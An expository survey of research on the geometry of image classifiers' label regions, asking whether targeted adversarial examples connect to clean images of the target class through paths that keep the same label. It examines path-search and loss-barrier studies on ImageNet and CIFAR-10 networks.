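# How targeted adversarial examples connect to clean images inside a classifier's label regions

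## Label regions, targeted adversarial examples and what it means to reach one

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which do many steps of simple arithmetic using constants tuned during training on pictures with known labels. Researchers test them on a few standard collections. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures, each made of 3,072 numbers, with ten labels such as "cat" and "truck". ImageNet holds photographs with 1,000 labels, and a typical network takes in each photograph as 150,528 numbers. A picture is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers, and the classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, including the many that look like television static.

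An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that they could make one from every image they tried, on every network they studied. The problem is still open. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a standard CIFAR-10 network that correctly labels 94.78% of clean (unaltered) test images. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

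Researchers disagree about why such pictures exist, and part of the disagreement is geometric. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a revolver until a network labels it "golf ball". The altered picture then shares a label with real photographs of golf balls. It may be possible to change it gradually into one of those photographs while the network labels every intermediate image "golf ball". Or the altered picture may lie in an isolated region, so that every such gradual change passes through some other label.

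### Scores, regions and boundaries

A classifier with L labels computes a score fᵢ(x) for each label i on an input x and returns the label with the largest score. The label region Rᵢ, also called a classification region or decision region, is the set of all inputs that receive label i. The regions for labels i and j meet at a decision boundary, where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) and no other label has a higher score. This equality is one equation in the d coordinates of x, so the boundary has d − 1 dimensions. It is a curve when d = 2, a surface when d = 3, and 3,071-dimensional for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates.

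The smallest label-changing perturbation of an image x is the shortest vector r for which x + r gets a different label from x. Its length is the distance from x to the nearest boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* that r meets this boundary at a right angle. Length usually means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, but the limit of 8 grey levels applies to the largest change to any single value.

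An untargeted adversarial example only has to receive some wrong label, while a targeted one has to receive a particular wrong label that the attacker picks beforehand, called the target label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats the untargeted attack as strictly weaker. The nearest image that receives the target label is at least as far from the original as the nearest image that receives any wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted task as an optimisation problem: given an original image x and a target label t, find the shortest perturbation r such that x + r receives t and every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, t) instead. The loss falls as the network's probability for t rises, and they chose the constant c by line search.

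In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) altered a photograph of a revolver so that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled it a golf ball. They adjusted the pixels over 1,024 small steps to lower the loss for "golf ball", with a penalty on the size of the change.

### The exact question

Every continuous path from the clean revolver image to the altered one crosses a decision boundary. The revolver score minus the highest rival score is positive at the clean image and negative at the altered one. Because scores vary continuously, this difference must be zero somewhere along the path. This is true of any network with continuous scores, so we learn nothing about a particular network from it.

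The open question is whether a continuous path leads from a clean golf ball to the altered revolver without leaving the golf-ball region. Fawzi and colleagues ask more generally whether, given two points x₁ and x₂ in the same region Rᵢ, there is a continuous curve γ: [0, 1] → Rᵢ with γ(0) = x₁ and γ(1) = x₂. Here x₁ is a clean golf ball, x₂ is the altered picture of the revolver and Rᵢ is the golf-ball region. The pictures along the curve need not look like golf balls, or like anything at all, as long as the classifier labels them as golf balls.

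This claim has weaker and stronger versions that are easy to confuse. The altered revolver image might connect to one clean golf-ball image, or to all of them, or the entire golf-ball region might be connected. A path within the region shows that its two endpoints are connected. No finite number of paths can show that the entire region is connected, because a separate piece might contain none of the sampled points. A failed search is even harder to interpret, because it may have missed a path that exists.

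Whether a region is connected can also depend on the space of allowed inputs. Salvatore and colleagues confine inputs to the pixel cube, in which every value lies between 0 and 1. Fawzi and colleagues define regions over the whole of d-dimensional space, and Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, also allow values outside the range that an image file can store. A region could be in one piece over the whole space but in two pieces inside the cube, if every path between the two pieces leaves the cube.

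### Convex, star-shaped, path-connected, simply connected

A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled disc is convex, but a crescent is not. A region is star-shaped if it contains at least one point from which the straight segment to every other point of the region stays inside it. A five-pointed star is star-shaped because its centre is such a point, but it is not convex because the segment between two neighbouring tips runs outside it.

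Path-connectedness is a weaker property. A region is path-connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path, however crooked, that stays inside the region. A horseshoe is path-connected, but a pair of islands is not. A region is simply connected if it is path-connected and every closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A horseshoe is also simply connected, but a flat washer (an annulus) is not, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without crossing the hole.

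Convex regions are always star-shaped, and star-shaped regions are always simply connected, but neither converse is always true. A simply connected region can still enclose a cavity. The rubber of a tennis ball is simply connected because any loop in it can slide around the cavity and shrink to a point. A loop gets caught only on a hole that goes right through, as in a doughnut. This can happen even in thousands of dimensions. Swaminathan and Akgün give the example of removing a flat subspace of D − 2 dimensions from D-dimensional space, which leaves a path-connected region containing loops that cannot shrink to a point.

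All of these terms also apply to a label's confidence set. Networks usually turn their scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the confidence set contains the inputs for which the network gives the label at least a stated probability. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, call it a superlevel set. Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9. Any threshold above one half keeps the confidence set inside the label region, because no other label can have as high a probability. The label region may be much larger, since with ten labels the highest probability can be barely more than one tenth.

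The confidence set contains the inputs to which the classifier assigns the label with a probability above a chosen threshold, and parts of it that are separate at a high threshold may be connected at a lower one. A path that keeps the probability above 0.9 also stays inside the label region, but a dip in confidence need not mean a change of label. The threshold also affects networks differently. According to Salvatore and colleagues, standard CIFAR-10 networks often give 95% or more to their predicted label. Robust networks, which small changes fool less often (typically because their training included adversarial examples with the correct labels), give 60% to 70% on correctly classified test images. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many clean images that a robust network classifies correctly.

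### Close to the boundary, and still in one piece

Suppose a classifier has two labels and assigns one where the linear score f(x) = w·x + b is positive and the other where it is negative. Let x have 3,072 pixel values, and let w have length 1 and equal entries, each 1/√3072, or about 0.018. Because w has length 1, f(x) is the distance from x to the boundary, with a sign that shows which side x is on. Suppose an image has f(x) = −0.5.

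*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest perturbation that brings an input to the boundary of a linear classifier as r = −f(x)w/‖w‖². Here it equals 0.5w, which brightens the picture faintly by adding about 0.009 to every pixel value, or 2.3 grey levels out of 255. A slightly larger perturbation in the same direction changes the label. The usual allowance of 8 grey levels is enough to change the label of images more than three times as far from the boundary.

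Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their account of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. More dimensions add terms to that sum without increasing ε. When an image has 150,528 values instead of 3,072, a distance of 0.5 spread equally across them changes each by only a third of a grey level.

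Yet both label regions are simple half-spaces, each consisting of everything on one side of a flat boundary. If f is positive at two points, it is positive everywhere on the segment between them, because its value there is a weighted average of two positive numbers. The straight segment from the altered image to any clean image with its new label therefore stays inside that label's region. The same is true of a linear classifier with many labels, because its regions are convex polyhedra, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show.

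Szegedy and colleagues altered the MNIST training digits so that a trained linear classifier with a 7.4% test error got all of them wrong. The average distortion was 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each altered digit lies in a convex region with all the clean digits that receive the same label.

Let a label region consist of two balls of radius 5 in the same 3,072-dimensional space, with their centres 20 apart, and let every point outside them have another label. Two random points in the pixel cube are typically about 22.6 apart, so this separation is ordinary. The images at the two centres and the image halfway between them, which has the other label, are all 5 units from the boundary, ten times as far as in the linear case. Shifting every pixel value by 8 grey levels, the usual limit, moves an image by only 1.74 units, so no change within that limit alters any of these three labels.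 Yet the two balls are not connected, because every path between them leaves the region.

The example requires its images to lie near the centres of the balls. Over 95% of the volume of a 3,072-dimensional ball lies within a thousandth of the radius from its surface, so points scattered evenly through the balls would nearly all be very close to the surface.

Radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond strongly only near a centre point, fit this picture fairly well, and a label with two distant centres would have a confidence set much like the two balls. An RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested on MNIST still mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The adversarial images therefore often reached a wrong label's region, but seldom the part of it where the network's confidence in that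 label was high.

Closeness to a boundary and connectedness are thus independent properties, and evidence about one of them is not evidence about the other.

### Pockets or broad directions

Szegedy and colleagues gave the earliest explanation, describing adversarial examples as "low-probability (high-dimensional) 'pockets' in the manifold" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an image. They suggested that the set of such examples might be extremely improbable yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such examples occur.

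The failure of random noise to find adversarial examples is weak evidence that they are isolated, because random sampling can also miss a wrong label that fills an entire half-space. In their measurements, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left MNIST digits hardly readable, yet networks still got 51% of them right, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. These results made it natural to think of adversarial examples as rare pockets, but the linear example behaves the same way, and its wrong label fills a half-space. If each of its 3,072 pixel values shifts by 0.009 with a random sign, the shifts nearly cancel and the score typically moves by 0.009, far less than the 0.5 required to flip the label.

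The comparison with rational numbers cannot be literally right either. If scores vary continuously and a label has the strictly highest score at some point, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that point, whereas the rationals contain no interval. The comparison could still hold loosely if a label's region consisted of many small pieces, with one near each image. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objected that nobody had explained why training should produce such a strange rule, beyond suggesting that deep networks are highly non-linear.

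A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets. They argued that the direction of the change matters, rather than the exact point, and that adversarial examples fill "broad subspaces". They moved a handwritten 4 along a single adversarial direction and recorded a network's scores at each step. The network gave wrong labels over long unbroken stretches of the line. They also cited transfer, the tendency of an example made for one network to fool others. If adversarial examples sat only at very precise locations, networks with different designs should seldom share them, but Szegedy and colleagues had already found that they often do.

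Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested the pockets more directly. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise of increasing strength and checked whether the wrong label survived. It disappeared completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the distortion that had created the example. Clean images kept their labels more reliably under noise, so the adversarial regions had some thickness but were thinner than the regions around clean images.

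The linear account has held up less well than the finding of broad regions that came with it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are unusually non-linear along adversarial directions, more so than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its altered copy share one linear piece of the network. *Multi-attacks* (2023) brings back the fragmented picture in a new form, estimating on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ distinct high-confidence regions in the pixel space around every image. This estimate relies on what the paper calls a simple toy theory, which infers the number of regions from how many images one perturbation can redirect at once. It does not test whether two regions with the same label connect somewhere else.

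The earlier experiments also don't show whether the region around a targeted adversarial example connects to clean images of the target class. If a revolver image altered to be classified as "golf ball" keeps that label for a long distance along one line, or when noise is added, the region around it has some extent. That region could still be an isolated pocket with no path to a clean golf ball. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues still described the common belief as being that label regions are disconnected and concentrated around data points, and they built a path search to test it.

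## Searches for a path from a clean image to an adversarial example

The search starts from two inputs with the same label and tries to join them by a chain of straight segments that stays inside their label region. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first described it in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), and their 2018 conference paper added measurements of the paths. As far as they knew, nobody had shown by experiment before that label regions are connected. In one test they joined clean images to targeted adversarial examples, which was the first direct attempt to answer the question about the revolver and the golf ball.

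Fawzi and colleagues searched for a path because they judged the problem too complex to address by theory. A deep network divides its input space into pieces on which its scores are linear, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. This growth doesn't determine whether the pieces that share a label join into one region or form many small, separate ones.

### Halving the line and repairing the midpoint

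Suppose we are searching for a path from x₁, a clean image of a golf ball, to x₂, an image of a revolver that someone has altered until the network labels it "golf ball".

1. Take the midpoint m = (x₁ + x₂)/2, an even blend of the two pictures.
2. If the network gives m some other label, find the shortest vector r for which m + r is labelled "golf ball", and replace m with m + r.
3. Check the labels along the segment from x₁ to m and along the segment from m to x₂. If every label is "golf ball", stop and return the path.
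4. Otherwise run the whole procedure again on the pair x₁ and m, and on the pair m and x₂, and join the two resulting paths.

When the straight line from x₁ to x₂ lies inside the region, step 3 succeeds at once and the search returns that line. Otherwise, the path bends. In an example from Fawzi and colleagues, the straight line between two clean photographs crosses four other label regions. The repaired path stays in one region and has three intermediate points, which they call anchor points.

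A computer can check only finitely many points on a segment, so the researchers spaced their checks at one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two original inputs. A direct path therefore gets about 10,000 checks. If two photographs differ by 90 grey levels at a typical pixel, neighbouring checks differ there by 0.009 of a grey level, far less than an image file can record.

The pseudocode has no rule for giving up, so the search can run forever when no path exists. If the two balls from the previous section are centred at 0 and 20 on a line, they cover −5 to 5 and 15 to 25. The first midpoint, 10, lies outside both balls, and the shortest repair moves it to 5 or 15. If it moves to 5, the segment from 5 to 20 still crosses the gap, so the search halves that segment and the repair moves the new midpoint from 12.5 to 15. The next segment runs from 5 to 15, and its midpoint is again 10.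 Every later round meets the same 10-unit gap, so the search never ends. The search could return a false path only if the gap were narrower than the spacing of the checks, here 0.002 units.

### Clean, adversarial and noise endpoints

Fawzi and colleagues ran the search on CaffeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. One end of each pair was always a random image from the validation set, which holds pictures kept out of training. They tried three kinds of partner for it, with 1,000 pairs of each kind:

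- another clean validation image to which the network gave the same label;
- a targeted adversarial example, made from an image with a different label by a perturbation that gave it the label of its partner;
- random noise, drawn from a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an image vector, and then perturbed until it received the label of its partner.

The pairing depended only on the network's labels. In the illustration, the network labels both the altered photograph and the altered noise "puma", though neither looks anything like a puma.

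In the preprint, they report that a path "always exists" for all three kinds of pair. In the conference version, they write more cautiously that the "evidence hints" at this. They describe the results as similar for three other ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, but give path measurements only for CaffeNet.

*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks (Supplementary material)* illustrates one of the adversarial pairs, which bear most directly on the question here. The straight line from the clean image to the adversarial example leaves the label region, but the bent path stays inside it. If the adversarial example were in an isolated pocket, as Szegedy and colleagues first imagined, the search would never have ended. The noise pairs extend the finding to inputs that never resembled a photograph, so the connection does not depend on both ends being natural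 images.

### Nearly straight paths

The paths had 10 anchor points on average. That figure is probably higher than the number of repairs, because the pseudocode adds every midpoint to the path, including those that already had the right label.

To measure how far a path strays from the direct line, Fawzi and colleagues add up the lengths of its segments and divide by the distance between its ends. For anchor points p₁ to pₙ between the ends p₀ and pₙ₊₁, the ratio is

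D(p) = (‖p₀ − p₁‖ + ‖p₁ − p₂‖ + … + ‖pₙ − pₙ₊₁‖) / ‖p₀ − pₙ₊₁‖.

The ratio of path length to straight-line distance averaged 1 + 10⁻⁴ over the three kinds of pair, so the paths were on average 0.01% longer than a straight line.

A path that is one part in ten thousand longer than the straight line between its ends can bend sideways by a much larger fraction of that line's length. Suppose the ends are a distance d apart and the path has a single bend, a distance h to the side of the midpoint. By Pythagoras, each half has length √((d/2)² + h²), so the ratio of the path's length to d is √(1 + 4h²/d²), or about 1 + 2h²/d² when h is small. Setting this equal to 1 + 10⁻⁴ gives h/d = √(0.00005), so the bend is about 0.7% of the distance between the ends.

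A path of that length strays farthest from the straight line when it has a single bend in the middle. For the two photographs that differ by 90 grey levels at a typical pixel value, the largest possible detour is about 0.6 of a grey level per value, compared with the 8 that attackers are usually allowed. Because the ratio is an average, some pairs will have needed a bigger detour and others none. Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless call these tiny deviations crucial, since many of the paths would leave the region without them.

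### The region is not convex

Fawzi and colleagues found that the label regions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19 are not convex, even if almost straight paths join everything in them. They averaged two or more clean validation images with the same label, using random weights that add up to one, and checked whether the mixture kept the label. In a convex region, every such mixture would keep it. Mixtures of two images kept it about 80% of the time, and mixtures of five or more usually lost it.

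The 80% is the share of random mixtures of two images that fall inside the region, and each mixture is one point on the segment between the two images. A segment can leave the region briefly and still have most of its points inside, so at most 80% of the segments lie wholly inside the region. The preprint describes the straight path between two validation images as belonging "overwhelmingly" to the region, which is fair for the points along it but overstates how many segments stay inside from end to end.

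The result for larger mixtures is harder to interpret. An equal blend of five unrelated photographs keeps only about 45% of their contrast (one divided by the square root of five) and looks like grey fog. A network may well give such a blend a different label, whatever the shape of the region nearer to the photographs. The regions are still not convex, because a convex region would contain every blend of the photographs in it.

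Fawzi and colleagues attribute the near-straight paths to the shape of the boundary, which curves mainly in directions that contribute little to the difference between two images. But they mixed only clean images, so the 80% figure does not apply to a line that ends at an adversarial example. Vrabel and colleagues later examined such lines by measuring the loss barrier, which is the network's highest loss for the shared label between the two ends.

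### How much a found path proves

Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally certify that a path stays inside its region, because the boundary could cross the path between two neighbouring checks. But they consider the checks conservative, especially for networks whose training penalised large weights, since this limits how sharply the boundary can bend. The weakest points are probably the repaired anchors, because the shortest repair moves a midpoint only to the edge of the region, so the path there runs right beside the boundary.

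An exact check is possible for networks in which every layer is piecewise linear, using the method in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. The method cuts a segment wherever the first layer passes from one linear piece to another. The first layer maps each part to another straight segment, which the method cuts in the same way for the second layer, and so on through the network. Linear maps preserve ratios along a line, so the method can find where each new cut falls on the original segment. After the last layer, every score changes linearly along each part, so if the golf-ball score is the highest at both ends of a part, it is the highest all the way along. A path with ten anchors has only eleven segments to check, although each may contain a great many parts.

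Limited coverage seems a bigger worry than a path briefly leaving the region between checks. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so 1,000 random pairs amount to about one per label. This is enough to be informative about all labels together, since if 0.3% of adversarial pairs had no path, 1,000 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. But it reveals very little about any one label. Suppose three of the labels had regions in two pieces, with half of the sampled inputs in each piece. One pair per label would miss all three splits with a probability of one in eight. The search rules out label regions being generally shattered, at least for this network and these kinds of endpoint, but a few regions could still be split, or there could be small pieces that the sampling seldom hits.

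The search as Fawzi and colleagues define it does not require the path to stay inside the pixel cube, the set of images whose pixel values an image file can store. A blend of two valid images is always inside the cube, so only the repairs could take a path between them outside it. Because the repairs are so small, the path would usually not go far outside, but a path that depends on leaving the cube would not show that the two images are connected inside it.

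### Each repair is itself an adversarial perturbation

Step 2 of the search looks for the smallest change that gives the midpoint a chosen label. Szegedy and colleagues defined the targeted adversarial perturbation in the same way, but also required pixel values to stay in range. A path from an altered revolver to a clean golf ball may therefore pass through a blend of the two pictures that the search has also altered to receive the label "golf ball". This is an inference from the method, not a reported result. Swaminathan and Akgün, who reused the path construction in 2026 on six newer ImageNet networks, fill in surfaces between the paths with a similar step, which they call "targeted DeepFool-style repair" after the DeepFool attack.

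If a network is easy to fool, nearly every blend of two pictures lies a short step from the target region, so the repairs will be short wherever the line runs. The ratio of 1 + 10⁻⁴ is therefore partly a measurement of how vulnerable the network is. Easy connection would then be a result of the vulnerability, so it would be circular to cite the paths as evidence that targeted adversarial examples exist because the target label's region is a single large body that reaches almost everywhere.

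Vulnerability alone does not account for the finding, however. It guarantees that the search can place an anchor near any midpoint, but not that the segment between two anchors stays inside the region. Suppose the target region consisted of tiny separate pieces, with one close to every point of the space. The network would be extremely vulnerable and every repair would succeed, but the segments between the pieces would leave the region and the search would keep halving them forever. In the experiment, the search stopped after about ten anchors. A typical segment was then roughly a tenth of the distance between the endpoints, while the repairs were at most 0.7% of that distance on average. The region therefore continued without a visible break for more than ten times the length of a repair.

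The word "adversarial" also fits some repairs better than others. A blend that is nine-tenths revolver plainly should not be labeled "golf ball". But an even blend of the two has no agreed correct label, so nudging it from one label to the other does not fool the classifier.

Testing an adversarially trained network would help separate the two readings, because such a network takes a larger perturbation to fool. If the search still found paths, even with longer detours, then connection would not depend on the network being easy to fool. If the search failed, the objection would be much stronger, though a failed search doesn't prove that no path exists. The four networks that Fawzi and colleagues name are ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so their results cannot decide between the two readings.

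### Lines between ships, without repairs

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) avoid the objection in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* by never altering the images. They trained a network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Instead of pixels, they gave it 200 wavelet coefficients for each image, which measure how strongly patterns of various sizes appear at various places. The network was 84.05% accurate on test images.

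They then took every test image of a ship that the network classified correctly and drew a straight line between each pair. To choose how far apart to check points along these lines, they used the network's Lipschitz constant, a cap on how much the output can change per unit of distance. In principle, such a cap can prove that the label stays the same between checks, because if the score for "ship" leads by some margin at one point and the lead can shrink only so fast, the label cannot change within a calculable distance. They used the cap more loosely, to choose a spacing at which the output changes almost linearly from one check to the next.

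Of these lines, 89% stayed inside the ship region. Lines that stayed inside linked each ship to at least 220 others, and chains of these lines connected every pair of ships. The same held for the training images.

The chains are unsurprising given the other two numbers. If the ships fell into two groups with no direct links between them, each group would need at least 221 members, because every ship has at least 220 direct links. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of ships, so even if all of them were used, over a third of all pairs would lack a direct link, but only 11% did.

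Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's chains of lines show only that the sampled ships are path-connected to one another. They conclude that the ship region is star-shaped, but this does not follow, because they report no ship linked directly to all the others.

Every link is a plain blend of two clean ship images, so adversarial repairs cannot explain this connection. However, the setting is easy. A line leaving the ship region can only enter the plane region, whereas an ImageNet photograph has 999 rival labels, and the space has 200 dimensions instead of thousands. The endpoints were also all clean and correctly classified. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed adversarial images in the same study and followed the line from an original image to its adversarial copy to see where it crosses the boundary. They did not test whether such a copy connects to clean images of its new label, so a plane altered to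 be classified as a ship might have connected to all of these ships or to none.

### Pulling a whole path into the region

Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, repeated the test on clean images with a different search. They used the image network ResNet50, trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. Their method, the nudged elastic band, comes from physical simulation, where it finds the easiest route between two states of a material. It starts with a row of points along the straight line between two images. Each step moves the points in directions that lower the network's loss for the shared label, while simulated springs between neighbours keep them about evenly spaced. The aim is to make the highest loss along the path as low as possible. Fawzi and colleagues moved a midpoint only as far as the boundary, but this method keeps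 moving the path towards inputs that the network labels with more confidence.

They tested 25 pairs. The straight line worked for 19 of them, and the elastic band found a bent path for the other six. The straight line's 76% success rate is close to the upper limit of 80% that follows from the mixtures of Fawzi and colleagues. The sample is too small to support a strong claim about exceptions. Even if 11% of all such pairs had no path, a random sample of 25 would contain no exceptions about 5% of the time.

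The objection about repairs also applies to the bent paths, because each step changes pixels to raise the score of a chosen label. Gu and Borovykh found that very few steps were enough. They add that the misclassified images along a path look much like the corrected ones, and they connect this with the fact that networks are known to be sensitive to small changes. Their bent paths are therefore further examples of gaps that can be closed by a change as small as an adversarial perturbation.

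They also looked for paths in latent space, where an image is represented by the numbers a hidden layer computes from it. At an early hidden layer, 14 of the 25 pairs had a straight path and 11 needed a bent one. At the last hidden layer, all 25 had a straight path. This was guaranteed, because ResNet50 computes its final scores from that layer by a linear function, and the label regions of a linear classifier are convex, so a straight path connects any two points with the same label. They read the result as a sign that successive layers disentangle the classes, but it would be the same for an untrained network.

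A path in latent space does not necessarily give a path between images, because a point halfway between two hidden-layer outputs may not be the output for any image. Only the search in the original input space is relevant to the question about adversarial examples, and both endpoints in that search were clean images. The paper's list of future experiments includes studying how misclassified inputs connect to the rest of the data.

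### Connected labels over separate groups of natural images

Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, infer that two images in the same category are not always connected. This does not contradict the results above, because their claim is about natural images rather than a network's label region. They consider the grid of all pictures with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and keep only those that look natural. A path in this set moves between adjacent grid points, and every picture along it must look natural. A blend of a revolver and a golf ball would break such a path, although it may lie well inside a network's golf-ball region.

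They base the inference on sparsity, meaning that a random grid point almost never looks like a natural image. In their model, natural images form groups, and mild operations such as filters can turn any member of a group into any other. A category may contain several groups with no natural images between them. Sparsity is weak support for this, because a rare set can still be connected. A thin curve drawn on a sheet of paper covers almost none of the sheet but is still in one piece. Natural images could be connected in the same way, for instance through the successive frames of a film.

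Fan and Yezzi cite Fawzi and colleagues and agree with them that a network's label regions tend to be connected. They argue that if photographs of golf balls form separate groups and the network puts them all into one region, it has to bend its boundary to create "somewhat arbitrary bridges" through the space between them. Decision trees, by contrast, classify by a series of yes-or-no tests and can easily give one label to many separate regions. Fan and Yezzi count the mismatch between separate groups of images and connected label regions among the key reasons for adversarial examples.

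On this account, an altered image of a revolver that the classifier labels "golf ball" might lie on a bridge between two groups of real golf ball images, and the connection between the groups would help cause adversarial examples rather than result from them. Testing this would mean checking whether adversarial examples occur more often between such groups than elsewhere. The experiments that Fan and Yezzi describe are about training data and don't locate a bridge or an adversarial example on one. They compare the value of different training images, add a category for random noise, and remove images that the network keeps misclassifying.

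## What the classifier says along the straight line

Fawzi and colleagues repaired the straight line wherever it left the label region and reported whether the repaired path stayed inside. They said little about how badly the line had failed before the repairs. Vrabel and colleagues measured this by recording the network's loss at many points on the line between two images. They compared lines that end at a second clean image with lines that end at an adversarial example.

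The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the label for an input. A loss of zero means p = 1, and each additional unit of loss divides p by about 2.7. For a network with 1,000 labels, an input with a loss below ln 2, or 0.69, is certain to be inside the label region because p is above one half. An input with a loss above ln 1000, or 6.91, is certain to be outside because p is below one thousandth, so some other label must have a probability above one thousandth. Between these values, whether the input is inside depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other labels.

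The idea of a loss barrier comes from research on network weights. Two separately trained networks usually have different weights, and researchers had found simple curves through weight space that connect the two networks and keep the training loss low. Vrabel and colleagues fix the weights and vary the image instead.

### Getting round the peak

The first example joins two photographs of jackfruit. GoogLeNet gives photographs like these a loss of about 0.0001 or less for the correct label, which is a probability of about 99.99% or more.

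1. Blend the two photographs in 1,000 different proportions and record the loss for "jackfruit" at each blend.
2. Take the blend with the highest loss and call it B.
3. Adjust the pixels of B over 1,024 small steps to lower the loss, moving only at right angles to the line between the photographs. One penalty discourages departures from B, and another discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Call the result B′.
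4. Draw straight lines from the first photograph to B′ and from B′ to the second, and measure the loss along both.
5. If either line has a peak above 0.001, repeat the procedure on that line.

The perpendicular restriction removes only one of the 150,528 dimensions of GoogLeNet's input space, so B can still move almost freely. Without the restriction, the optimisation could lower the loss by moving B along the line towards one of the photographs, which would leave the peak on the path.

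The jackfruit example needed only one round. The loss stayed below 0.001 along the new path, so the probability of "jackfruit" stayed above 99.9%. B′ looked almost the same as B, and the largest change to any pixel value was 1% to 5% of the image's highest value, or about 3 to 13 grey levels if that value is 255. Vrabel and colleagues remark that finding B′ resembles making an adversarial example, so the objection to the repairs of Fawzi and colleagues applies here too.

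A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave similar results on ImageNet, as did three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Some CIFAR-10 pairs had no barrier. Vrabel and colleagues suspect this is because the test set overlaps with the training set and the networks had memorised those images. Newer transformers, trained with more regularisation and more varied data, never gave a validation image a loss much below 0.05, so the usual threshold of 0.001 cannot apply to them. The researchers still connected such images in a few trials, typically with three or more segments.

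### The golf ball and the revolver

They then applied the procedure to a clean golf ball image and the revolver image they had altered until GoogLeNet labelled it "golf ball". After one round, the lines on either side of B′ still had peaks, lower than the original one but well above 0.001. Further rounds on each line removed these peaks. The altered revolver therefore connects to the clean golf ball at very high confidence, but the path needs more bends than the one between two jackfruits.

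Unlike the preprint, the published version of the paper (2025) suggests that adversarial examples may lie closer to the edge of the set of low-loss inputs, because they started as images of another class. Vrabel and colleagues did not measure the distance to that edge, but another of their tests fits the hypothesis. They grew two "golf ball" inputs out of random noise. One looked slightly like a golf ball and the other contained only fine-grained patterns, yet a single round joined them and left practically no secondary peaks. An input can evidently look nothing like a golf ball and still be easy to connect. The altered revolver may be harder to connect because it still contains a revolver. However, this test covered only one pair, and the loss was practically zero at both ends, which must have made the connection easier.

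### Five thousand pairs of each kind

To see whether the revolver was typical, Vrabel and colleagues drew seven pairs of validation photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and dropped the two pairs per class whose losses differed most. This left 5,000 clean pairs. They made another 5,000 pairs by replacing one photograph in each pair with an image from a random other class, which they altered over 512 steps so that the classifier would give it the remaining photograph's label. They checked the straight line between the two images in each pair at 250 points.

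The median peak loss was 1.79 on lines between two clean images and 5.99 on lines between a clean image and an adversarial example. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.0025, so half of the lines to adversarial examples contain a point where the network gives the target label a probability of about 0.0025 or less.

For "golf ball" to remain the top label at 0.0025, the other 0.9975 would have to be spread across at least 400 labels, each with a lower probability. A blend of two photographs is very unlikely to produce such a near-tie, so the line has almost certainly left the golf-ball region. A probability of 0.17 is ambiguous, because "golf ball" would still be the top label if five others shared the rest equally, but not if one of them had 0.2.

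One end of the line may already have a high loss, so the peak alone is not quite a fair measure. Vrabel and colleagues also report the gap, the peak minus the loss at the worse end. The median gap was 0.47 for clean pairs and 5.30 for adversarial ones. Converting these gaps to probabilities in the same way, the label's probability typically falls to 63% of its value at the worse end in a clean pair, and to 0.5% of that value in an adversarial pair.

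Subtracting the mean gap from the mean peak gives the mean loss at the endpoint with the higher loss, which is 2.27 − 1.00 = 1.27 for clean pairs and 5.82 − 5.19 = 0.63 for adversarial pairs. The selection rule did not require GoogLeNet to label both photographs correctly, and a mean loss of 1.27 suggests that it often mislabeled one of them. Some of the peaks between clean images are therefore just the high loss of a badly classified photograph at one end, so the peaks understate how much the two kinds of line differ.

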